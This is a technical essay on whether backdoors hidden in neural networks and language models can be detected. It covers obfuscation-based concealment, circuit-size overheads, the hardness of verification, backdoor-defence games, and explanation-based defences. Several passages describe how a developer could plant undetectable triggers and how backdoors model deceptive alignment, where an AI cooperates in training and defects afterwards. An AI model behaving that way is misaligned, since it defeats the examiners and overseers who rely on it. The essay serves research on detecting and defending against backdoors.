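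No fixed puzzle can defeat every efficient test. If a puzzle has an n-bit solution, a test with that solution written into it recognises the puzzle immediately. The examiner may not know which test this is, but the definition requires every efficient test to fail. The dishonest developer therefore has to choose the puzzle at random, from a distribution on which every efficient test does hardly better than guessing. Cryptographers call this property average-case hardness.

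The difficulty of factoring depends on how the numbers are chosen. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of a randomly chosen number is often trivial. But nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two large random primes on an ordinary computer. By definition, one-way functions are hard to reverse on randomly chosen inputs, and their existence implies that P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse, so the theorem rests on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

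### The objection about honest models

The most serious objection is that, under the theorem, even the honestly produced models used as the standard of comparison must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them "more contrived and less natural" than ordinary networks. Bogdanov and colleagues, who raise this objection, also note that known constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) are far too inefficient for practical use.

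No widely used language model is produced by such a pipeline. A client who orders an ordinary transformer and receives a network of scrambled gates would notice the difference at once, whether or not the network had a backdoor. The client could refuse every obfuscated model, and the theorem would then not apply to the models they accept. Those models could still have backdoors, and it might still be impossible to find them.

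Kalavasis and colleagues give reasons why honest firms might want to obfuscate their models. Competitors can use published weights to learn how a model works or reuse parts of it, and the weights can also reveal private training data. With a good obfuscator, a firm could let users run its model on their own hardware without giving away these secrets. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code.

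This shows a motive for obfuscation, but part of the argument relies on a stronger guarantee than iO gives. Kalavasis and colleagues write that users of an obfuscated model would learn nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. This guarantee, called virtual black-box obfuscation, is impossible in general. iO offers the best protection possible at a given size. If a secret can't be efficiently extracted from the obfuscated version of some equivalent circuit of the same size, it can't be efficiently extracted from the obfuscated original either, because no efficient test can tell the two obfuscated circuits apart. But such an equivalent circuit may not exist. Obfuscation also leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so a model that outputs a private document when prompted will still do so once obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that obfuscation does not stop attacks that use only inputs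 and outputs.

Companies also have little reason at present to obfuscate their models to protect the weights. Those that want to protect their weights usually keep them on their own servers and sell access, so outside examiners have only black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem is closer to that situation and doesn't require obfuscation. Companies that publish weights generally want others to be able to adapt the model, and a network of logic gates is difficult to train further. Obfuscation would mainly suit a company that wants users to run its model but not to change or study it.

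Bogdanov and colleagues prove, without using obfuscation, that a trainer can plant a backdoor that even an examiner with unlimited computing power can barely detect. Their theorem applies to feedforward networks whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that shortens the input, and whose other layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Text meets the condition on inputs, but a language model's first layer is normally a look-up table adjusted by training, so the theorem doesn't cover current language models.

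All of these theorems concern a trainer who controls more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot have this kind of cryptographic protection if it enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples.

### The assumptions behind iO

For almost two decades, nobody could base iO on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for long. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed it from four that they had:

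| Assumption | What attackers are assumed to be unable to do |
|---|---|
| Learning with errors | Solve linear equations with remainders when every answer is slightly wrong |
| Learning parity with noise | Solve linear equations when a small share of the answers is completely wrong |
| A very simple pseudorandom generator | Tell its output from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits |
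| Decision Diffie–Hellman in certain groups | Tell gᵃᵇ from a random element of the group when given g, gᵃ and gᵇ |

The construction needs each assumption in a strong, "subexponential" form. The problems must resist even attacks whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but stays well below exponential.

The Diffie–Hellman assumption fails against quantum computers, which can efficiently recover a from g and gᵃ. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) note this gap and point to several newer constructions that might withstand quantum attacks. The question was still open in December 2025, and Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, call the existence of quantum-resistant iO the most pressing question in the field. They write that all current lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, many of which other researchers have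 already broken. The case for Theorem 4.9 is therefore much stronger against examiners with ordinary computers than against those with large quantum computers.

Learning with errors is a lattice problem, and AI systems have found new results about lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two new encryption standards, but it is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Three researchers interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

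The two standards use structured lattices, whose extra regularity allows shorter keys. Anthropic wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. Jain, Lin and Sahai use the unstructured form of learning with errors, so these papers are, if anything, mildly reassuring for iO. In 2022 the same three researchers also published a construction that does not need learning with errors.

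If an attack broke one of the four assumptions, iO might still be possible through another construction, and Theorem 4.9 assumes only that some efficient obfuscator exists. But cryptographers would lose one of their main reasons for believing that one does. The assumption that one-way functions exist is safer, because only one of the many unrelated candidates has to be secure.

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. The statement names no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the findings affect any of the four assumptions behind iO.

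## How much larger does concealment make a model?

The concealment in Theorem 4.9 makes a model larger in three ways. The hidden behaviour needs its own gates, the honest circuit needs idle gates to match the size of the decoy, and obfuscating a circuit enlarges it. These increases add to the growth from translating the model into gates, which turns 8 billion weights into about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ gates for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

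### Gates for the hidden behaviour

Cryptographers publish exact gate counts for standard functions because some cryptographic protocols run on circuits. *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, by Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues, lists 6,400 AND, 28,176 XOR and 2,087 NOT gates for AES-128, a cipher widely used on the internet. That totals 36,663 gates, fewer than the 44,899 in their circuit for multiplying two 64-bit floating-point numbers. The example model has about as many gates as 90 billion copies of the AES-128 circuit.

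Checking for a single phrase takes even fewer gates. Testing for an eight-token phrase at one starting point takes seven AND gates, because one-hot codes give each token its own wire. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 993 possible starting points, so combining the results takes 992 OR gates.

| Added function | Gates | Share of the model's 3.3 × 10¹⁵ gates |
|---|---|---|
| Check for an eight-token phrase | 7,943 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
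| AES-128 | 36,663 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One step of the hash function SHA-256 | 135,073 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A second model of the same size | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |

The last row matters because the hidden behaviour f̂ in Theorem 4.9 can be an entirely different language model, in which case the circuit roughly doubles in size. If f̂ differs from the original model only in how it picks the final token, the two can share nearly all their gates.

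Training a backdoor into an ordinary network does not make the network larger, because training changes the values of the weights but not their number.

### Padding

A NOT gate whose output connects to nothing is an idle gate. Before obfuscation, anyone can trace the wires back from the circuit's outputs and delete every gate the trace doesn't reach.

The amount of padding determines which backdoors the theorem covers. Padding the example model by one millionth adds 3.3 billion idle gates. That is enough for a hidden function 90,000 times the size of AES, but not for a second language model, which would require doubling the honest circuit.

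Padding isn't suspicious in itself. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that many uses of iO require it, because the security proof replaces the program with a larger one at an intermediate step. The paper also cites a proof that some uses cannot avoid padding.

### Why there is no baseline for excess gates

An examiner trying to find a hidden function by counting gates has to know how many gates the model should have. Legitimate design choices change that number far more than adding a cipher such as AES does. Grouping inputs by weight, for example, reduces it to about a seventh. Even if a contract fixed the number of gates, a dishonest developer could offset the gates AES adds by removing one in every 90 billion elsewhere.

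The obvious baseline is the smallest circuit that computes the function. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem is to decide, given a function's complete truth table and a number s, whether a circuit with at most s gates computes it. The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed circuit against every row. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) reports that it was still unknown in March 2026 whether the problem is NP-complete, and so as hard as any problem in NP, and describes the question as at least 75 years old.

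Theorists have proved more about its variants. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) lists several that are NP-hard, including the versions for functions with many outputs and for partial functions, whose tables leave some outputs unspecified. Both features fit a language model, which has an output for every token and no prescribed answer for invalid codes. The first hardness proof for partial functions assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT much faster than exhaustive search. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false, so the first proof no longer establishes hardness. A later proof, which uses a randomised reduction, does not need the hypothesis.

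The evidence that the standard problem is hard is only indirect. Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, proves hardness in a setting where all circuits can consult the same random function. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) prove that an approximate version of a related problem is NP-hard, but they assume that a conjecture about the length of logical proofs is true and that a strong form of iO exists.

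An examiner has to work from a language model's circuit because its truth table would be impossibly long. Finding the minimum size from a circuit is NP-hard. To see why, take any circuit C with one output, add two new inputs y and z, and consider the function C AND y AND z. If C never outputs 1, the function is always 0 and needs no gates. If C sometimes outputs 1, the function depends on both y and z, so it needs at least one gate. Anyone who could compute minimum sizes could therefore decide whether an arbitrary circuit ever outputs 1, which is an NP-complete problem.

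NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but minimising even small circuits is difficult in practice. According to *Circuit Complexity*, from the US standards institute NIST, finding an optimal circuit, or even recognising one, is intractable for functions of very few inputs. NIST's circuit for the substitution step in AES, which has only eight input bits, uses 113 gates. Of these, 32 are AND gates, and nobody knows whether 31 would be enough. (AES-128 performs this step 200 times, which accounts for all 6,400 AND gates in the published circuit.) NIST's researchers also reduced a standard circuit for a common error-correcting code from 768 gates to 412, so nearly half the original gates were unnecessary, even though none of them hid anything.

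The examiner's baseline should be the smallest circuit for the model that the developer was supposed to deliver. Even a machine that always found the smallest circuit for a given model could not get this baseline from the backdoored model. A branch that some secret input can reach is part of what the backdoored model computes, so its smallest circuit includes that branch. The proof of Theorem 4.9 would still fail if such a machine existed, because the machine would remove the unreachable branch from the decoy but leave the reachable one in the backdoored circuit.

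### A lower bound on the cost of obfuscation

The third kind of growth, from obfuscation, cannot be arbitrarily small. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, consider efficient obfuscators for circuits with many outputs. They prove that there is a constant b such that no secure obfuscator can keep its output within

s + s/(b · log s) + λᶜ

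gates for every circuit of s gates, whatever the constant c. Here λ is the security parameter. The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this. The fast 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 doesn't contradict it, because, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out, that algorithm still takes more than polynomial time.

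The assumption that NP is not contained in BPP cannot be weakened. If NP were contained in BPP, an obfuscator could efficiently search a list of circuits, ordered from smallest to largest, for the first one equivalent to its input, and it would add no gates.

For s = 3.3 × 10¹⁵, log₂ s is about 52 and s/log₂ s is about 6.4 × 10¹³. If b were 1, the bound would be an overhead of about 2% of the model, or as many gates as 1.7 billion copies of AES. A larger b would lower the figure, and the theorem establishes only that some b exists. The theorem is also asymptotic, and it guarantees that every secure obfuscator exceeds the bound on some circuits, which need not include any language model. The 2% therefore indicates the scale of the overhead but is not a minimum for this model.

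The proof shows that an obfuscator with too little overhead would break a hash function, which shortens a string x to a value H(x). The hash functions in question have the property that, given a random x, no efficient algorithm finds a different string with the same value. They exist if iO exists and NP is not contained in BPP. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Turn the puzzle "find a string whose hash is H(x)" into the truth table of a function F. The translation works in both directions: every solution gives a small circuit for F, and every circuit for F that is close to the minimum size gives a solution.
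2. Use x to build a small circuit for F, and obfuscate it.
3. If the obfuscator adds few gates, the result is still close to the minimum size, so one can read a solution from it.
4. A different solution would have led to an equivalent circuit of the same size. By the iO guarantee, the obfuscated circuit does not reveal which solution went into it, so the solution that comes out often differs from x. This breaks the hash function.

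The first step needs a proof that even approximating the minimum circuit size is NP-hard. Lu and colleagues prove this for functions with many outputs. The link between obfuscation and circuit size comes from *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2024). Mazor and Pass used the link in the opposite direction, assuming that iO exists and concluding that approximate circuit minimisation is not NP-complete under this kind of two-way translation.

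A second proof by Lu and colleagues shows more directly why concealment requires extra gates. Their function outputs many tables of random-looking bits and one further table, r. Two of the tables, at secret positions, are encryptions of r under different keys. One circuit obtains r by decrypting the first encryption, and another by decrypting the second. The circuits are equivalent, so an obfuscator has to hide which encryption the circuit reads. But producing the tables uses nearly all the gates. An obfuscator that can add only a few extra gates has too few left to read more than a few tables, and an examiner who knows one of the two positions can check whether the remaining gates read the table there. This argument is simpler but gives a weaker bound, since it rules out only overheads well below √s, which is about 57 million gates for the example model.

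The theorem leaves open whether circuits with a single output, such as a yes-or-no loan classifier, can be obfuscated with less overhead. It also doesn't exclude an overhead of, say, 10% for language models. Lu and colleagues know of no barrier to extending their method to rule out iO altogether, in which case Theorem 4.9 would lose one of its assumptions.

### Short programs and large networks

Upper bounds on how much obfuscation enlarges a program depend on how one measures size. Jain, Jin and colleagues measure the length of the program's description as a Turing machine. Earlier methods produced obfuscated programs about twice as long as the original, and theirs produces shorter ones for a large class of programs.

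The factor of two comes from a method for changing one program into an equivalent one a few bits at a time. The method starts with the first program and an equally long stretch of padding. It writes the second program into the padding, changes the starting point so that the second program runs, and then erases the first. Every intermediate program does the same thing. The process needs roughly enough space for both programs, and this determines the length of the obfuscated program.

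Some pairs of equivalent programs need much less space. Converting a program that always outputs 0 into any equivalent program of the same length takes almost no extra space, so its obfuscated version is hardly longer than the original. For a batch of k programs of length ℓ, the method of Jain, Jin and colleagues needs about (k + 1)ℓ bits instead of 2kℓ. It can also move the padding into a public random string, which leaves the obfuscated program only slightly longer than the original.

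The general theorem assumes a form of iO in which the obfuscated program's length does not depend on the length of its input. Cryptographers have candidate constructions, but they have based this form of iO on well-studied assumptions only for programs whose equivalence can be proved in PV, a restricted logical theory. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) has since weakened the assumptions for that case.

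A short program can require a large network, because a program can repeat one line a billion times, whereas a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition. The example model's weights take up 8 gigabytes. An obfuscated program of less than 16 gigabytes may run far longer than the original, because the method allows the running time to grow polynomially. If 10¹³ steps became 10²⁶, the standard translation would produce a network with more than 10²⁶ gates, at least 30 billion times as many as the direct translation. The original model is a smaller network that computes the same function, but releasing it would undo the obfuscation.

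A developer could try to publish most of the model openly and obfuscate only a small secret part. Jain, Jin and colleagues show how to keep the obfuscated program short in this case, under similar assumptions. But Lu and colleagues prove that, if NP is not contained in BPP, the obfuscated part cannot in general be a small circuit that looks up what it needs in the public data. A short obfuscated program may have to process all the public data every time it runs, and a network needs gates for that work.

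*Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence* (Shi, Ma and Dai, 2025) also limits the running time. The obfuscated circuit's size and evaluation time grow almost in proportion to the size of the original circuit plus the length of a proof that the two circuits being compared are equivalent. This helps only when a short proof exists. Depending on the cryptography involved, a program with an unreachable branch may or may not have a short proof that the branch is unreachable, so the result does not automatically apply to the decoy in Theorem 4.9.

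Without such a proof, known security arguments in effect go through every possible input, so the security parameter λ has to grow with the input's length. A 1,000-token prompt takes 16,000 bits in binary. If breaking the underlying problem took 2^√λ steps, λ would have to exceed 16,000², or 256 million. Cryptographers often use 128. It is an open question whether every security proof requires λ to grow with input length.

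### What working implementations cost

Machina iO, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, has built and tested part of an obfuscator called Diamond iO. Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit with it can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge newsletter based on an interview with the team. A function from four bits to one bit fits in a 16-bit table, so the file is about 25 billion times as long as the table.

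Even these figures are too low for a complete obfuscator. Suegami (2025) reports in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* that the implementation encrypted a built-in key instead of the whole circuit, could do only linear operations on encrypted data, and omitted the step that turns a weaker form of obfuscation into full iO. The team also found that one component could not be proven secure, and warned that its parameters might be too optimistic.

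The June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) still opens by calling iO "far from practical". The researchers estimate that they have made one stage of the computation, formerly a major bottleneck, at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That stage now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total evaluation time, and decryption takes nearly all the rest. So if the improved stage took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, about two million times the age of the universe. The scheme's security also depends partly on a new lattice assumption that the team introduced.

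Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 essay. According to the Turkish news report *Vitalik Buterin gizli oylama için yeni bir kriptografi yolu önerdi*, he wrote that provably secure schemes would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe. He thought years of optimisation might cut this to a day on a powerful graphics card, but he was writing about private voting, which needs a far smaller program than a language model.

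The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. In another version of the roadmap, the target could also be met with a cost estimate instead of a working demonstration. According to that version, a technique needed for longer inputs had been designed but not implemented. At 16 bits per token, 64 bits hold four tokens, and the measured circuit's four bits hold less than one.

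A language model converted to a circuit would be hard to store even before obfuscation. A general list of its 3.3 × 10¹⁵ gates must record each gate's two inputs, at about 52 bits per input. The file would be about 43 petabytes, more than five million times the size of the original model.

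## Can hidden behaviour be found?

To be sure that a language model never produces a forbidden output, an examiner has to rule out every possible prompt. If the model is a circuit, a few extra gates can check its output, so that the whole circuit outputs 1 exactly when the model's answer is forbidden. Deciding whether any input makes this circuit output 1 is circuit satisfiability, which is NP-complete. One run of the model is enough to confirm that a given prompt produces a forbidden output, but nobody knows an efficient way to find such a prompt in every case where one exists.

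The examiner may instead have a trusted model and want to know whether the delivered one always behaves the same way. XOR gates can compare the two models' outputs, and the models are equivalent if no prompt makes the outputs differ. A prompt on which they differ is a short proof that the models are not equivalent, but there is no obvious short proof that they are. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, notes that deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is as hard as any problem in coNP. He proves the same for circuits made only of reversible gates, whose outputs always determine their inputs.

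Both results carry over to neural networks, because any circuit translates into a ReLU network of about the same size. With a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, a prompt of n tokens carries n bits, and the network produces the forbidden output on some prompt exactly when the circuit outputs 1 on some input. An efficient checker for networks could therefore be used to check circuits efficiently. Limiting the depth doesn't help, because the satisfiability problem is NP-complete even for an AND of small ORs, and a transformer with blank tokens can evaluate such a formula in a few layers.

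### Worst cases and typical cases

If P ≠ NP, these theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every network. They don't show that the difficult networks resemble the ones people train. How hard a hidden rule is to find depends heavily on how it is built. Suppose a rule reacts to one phrase of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains the phrase with probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵, so random testing will almost certainly miss it. But if the rule is just a group of AND gates, an examiner with the gate diagram can find the phrase by tracing the wires back from the forbidden output.

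Theorem 4.9 relies on one-way functions because worst-case hardness is not enough to hide a backdoor. Even average-case hardness may not be enough to give one-way functions. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima call it a long-standing open question whether they exist if NP problems are hard on average. Ilango and Lombardi propose indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as a general way to bridge the gap between worst-case and average-case hardness. So if iO exists, worst-case theorems may be more informative about deliberately hidden behaviour.

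### A game about one suspicious input

Monitoring a model in use is easier than certifying it in advance, because a monitor only has to judge the current prompt. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes monitoring as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game map n bits to 0 or 1 and belong to a class F that both players know, such as small decision trees.

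1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution gives the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, and the probability that it disagrees with f on a random input must be at most ε.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a new random input, or f* and the trigger x*.
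5. The defender accepts or rejects. They have the full description of the function they received, and they can run it on as many random inputs as time allows.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one. They also win if they receive an f* that breaks the rules in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

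The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Suppose F consists of the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could let f output 1 only on x* and let f* output 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so no method could do better than guessing.

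Under the actual rules, this class is easy to defend. The attacker has to commit to an f that outputs 1 on some input, and x* is almost certainly a different input. To change the answer on x*, f* has to output 1 on x*, so the defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input they received. With 20 input bits and uniformly random inputs, this rejects a clean pair only about once in a million games.

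### Defence without computing limits

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if x is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1. Some choice of t gives either answer on any single number, but no choice of t outputs 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger.

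Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender's method is to predict what the original f would have answered on the suspicious input. They label about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function they received, learn a rule from these examples, and apply it to the suspicious input. If the function is backdoored, the examples include one of its altered answers with a probability of at most 1/5. The defender repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's own answer, they reject.

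If F has VC dimension d, the proof gives an error probability of about 15dε. For d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that is 1.5%. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because the defender can collect more clean examples before running into an altered one. If ε is as large as 1/d, the defence fails. The attacker can choose d inputs on which F allows every pattern of answers, and change the answer on one of them. The original and altered patterns are then equally plausible, so the defender can't use the other answers to detect the change.

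A rough calculation applies this to a yes-or-no question about the example model's output, such as whether the next token is forbidden. A class of functions with N-bit descriptions has a VC dimension of at most N, and the model has 8 billion 8-bit weights, so the VC dimension here is at most 6.4 × 10¹⁰. The defender would be right about 99% of the time if the backdoor affected fewer than one prompt in 10¹⁴, and an eight-token phrase could easily be that rare. But each vote would need about 2 × 10¹³ labelled prompts, and the learning method in the proof takes exponential time.

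### Defence in polynomial time

If F has an efficient learning algorithm, that algorithm can replace the exponential one. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a rule that is very likely to be nearly right. Christiano and colleagues show that every such class is efficiently defendable if ε is smaller than some inverse polynomial.

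The converse fails, because the defender can win even when the functions can't be learned efficiently, although the counterexample is artificial. It uses 2ⁿ functions whose answers are all random. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't choose a legal f* and the defender wins automatically. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function, because its answers on some inputs give no information about its answers on others.

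Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree tests one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches, and reject the input if the leaf is too deep.

A leaf at depth k fixes k bits, so a fraction 1/2ᵏ of all inputs reaches it. Suppose the trigger x* reaches depth j in the original tree and depth k in the backdoored one. Every input that agrees with x* on the bits tested along both paths gets the same two conflicting answers, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 1/2^(j+k) of inputs. If they disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and ε is below 1/2⁴⁰, j + k must be more than 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 or more with probability below 0.1%. The trigger is random, so j is almost always less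 than 20, which makes k more than 20. Rejecting inputs that reach depth 20 or more therefore catches nearly every backdoor and raises almost no false alarms.

This defence takes a single run of the tree, which is faster than any algorithm that has to learn the tree from examples. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it looks at how the function arrives at its answer. They hope that similar methods work for other classes, but they also describe an obstacle found by Thomas Read. One might look for inputs that send an unusual combination of bits into some gate. For the formula f = xₙ AND xₙ₋₁, Read wrote a backdoored version that differs on only one input, and arranged it so that every gate receives every combination of bits at least an eighth of the time. No gate ever does anything unusual. But the same function also equals

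(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁),

and in this form the first bracket is almost never 1, which gives the backdoor away. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it.

### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. This is in some respects stronger than Theorem 4.9 of Kalavasis and colleagues, in which the examiner has the model but not the trigger, because here the defender has the trigger and still can't do noticeably better than guessing.

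The original function in the proof is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key. The backdoored function differs from it only on the input x*. The proof compares the two through a third circuit, which treats x* as a special case but still returns the original answer there. This circuit computes the same function as the original, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable to any efficient test. The third circuit and the backdoored one differ only in the answer stored for x*. Both contain a weakened form of the key that reveals nothing about the correct answer, so no efficient test can determine which stored answer is correct.

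The theorem transfers to neural networks through the usual translation. The same reservation applies as for Theorem 4.9, because even the clean function is an obfuscated circuit. A pseudorandom function is also very different from a useful model. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. A positive answer would matter for language models, because each forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision translates into such a circuit.

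Researchers study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate during training and to stop when it notices that training is over. Nobody picks the trigger at random in that case, so a defence that depends on a random trigger may not work. Defences based on learning have a further weakness, because similar learning produced the deceptive system. However, a developer would have the entire training history, which may reveal behaviour hidden in the weights. Similarly, in the proof about circuits, a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger.

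### Do surprising circuits have short explanations?

A mechanistic defence needs a structure to inspect, and an obfuscated circuit might not have one that anybody can recognise. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspect that circuits with very surprising properties always have a reason for them. They start from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

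The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The surprising property P is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output does so with a probability of 1/1,024. The expected number of cases is therefore about 1,024, and the probability of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property, and the explanation can be short. For example, a circuit that inverts every bit always turns final zeros into ones.

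The conjecture is that a polynomial-time program exists that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, and accepts or rejects. It has to meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, it accepts some explanation of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, it accepts no explanation at all.

An accepted explanation is therefore strong evidence that a circuit has P, rather than a proof. If the program had to reject every circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The 99% condition allows the program to accept some circuits that lack P, and it cannot avoid doing so. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern has P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. The only apparent explanation for P is that the first n bits stay the same,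 but this is also true of circuits of this kind that lack P.

ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. But a program could check this fairly well by trying random inputs, without needing an explanation. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* later showed that, with one further assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions.

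### The version for random neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing the reversible circuits with randomly initialised neural networks. The surprising property is now that no input from a given set makes all of the network's outputs negative. This is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, so they work out when that is true.

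For very wide networks, the answer depends on the activation function σ, the fixed function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. With suitably scaled weights, the outputs become nearly independent as depth increases exactly when σ is nonlinear and has an average of zero over normally distributed inputs:

E[σ(z)] = 0 for z drawn from N(0, 1).

Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not, because its outputs are never negative. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs and 0.49 after two, and it keeps rising towards 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from every ReLU output fixes this, and small correlations then shrink by about a quarter with each layer. The proof uses an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth.

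Dunbar and Aaronson regard the conjecture as a way to measure the limits of interpretability. If it is true, rare behaviour leaves a structure that a program can check. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect them in AI models.

### What the conjecture would give a defender

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that explanations exist and that a program can check them. Finding an explanation could still take exponential time, and people might not understand it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) intends to use explanations in automatic tools. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a tool that would determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

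The 99% condition is about random circuits, so it offers no protection against a designed one. A dishonest developer could build a circuit that falls in the remaining 1%, such as a model that avoids a forbidden output on every prompt except one secret trigger. The checking program might accept the same explanation for this model as for one that always avoids the output, and the conjecture would still hold. The conjecture is therefore compatible with iO and with undetectable backdoors. It could be more useful against behaviour that arises in training without anyone trying to hide it, but it would first have to be extended from random networks to trained ones.

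ARC researchers write that a refutation might make them lose faith that neural networks are explainable in their sense, and lead them to change their research direction.

### Repair without detection

A client may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can remove any backdoor it might have. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

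They build on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs without looking for the inputs on which they fail. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting modulo a large number gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, one picks a random number u and runs the program three times, to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. For 27 + 58 with u = 41, the steps are 27 + 41 = 68, 58 − 41 = 17 and 68 + 17 = 85. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of a wrong answer to about 1%.

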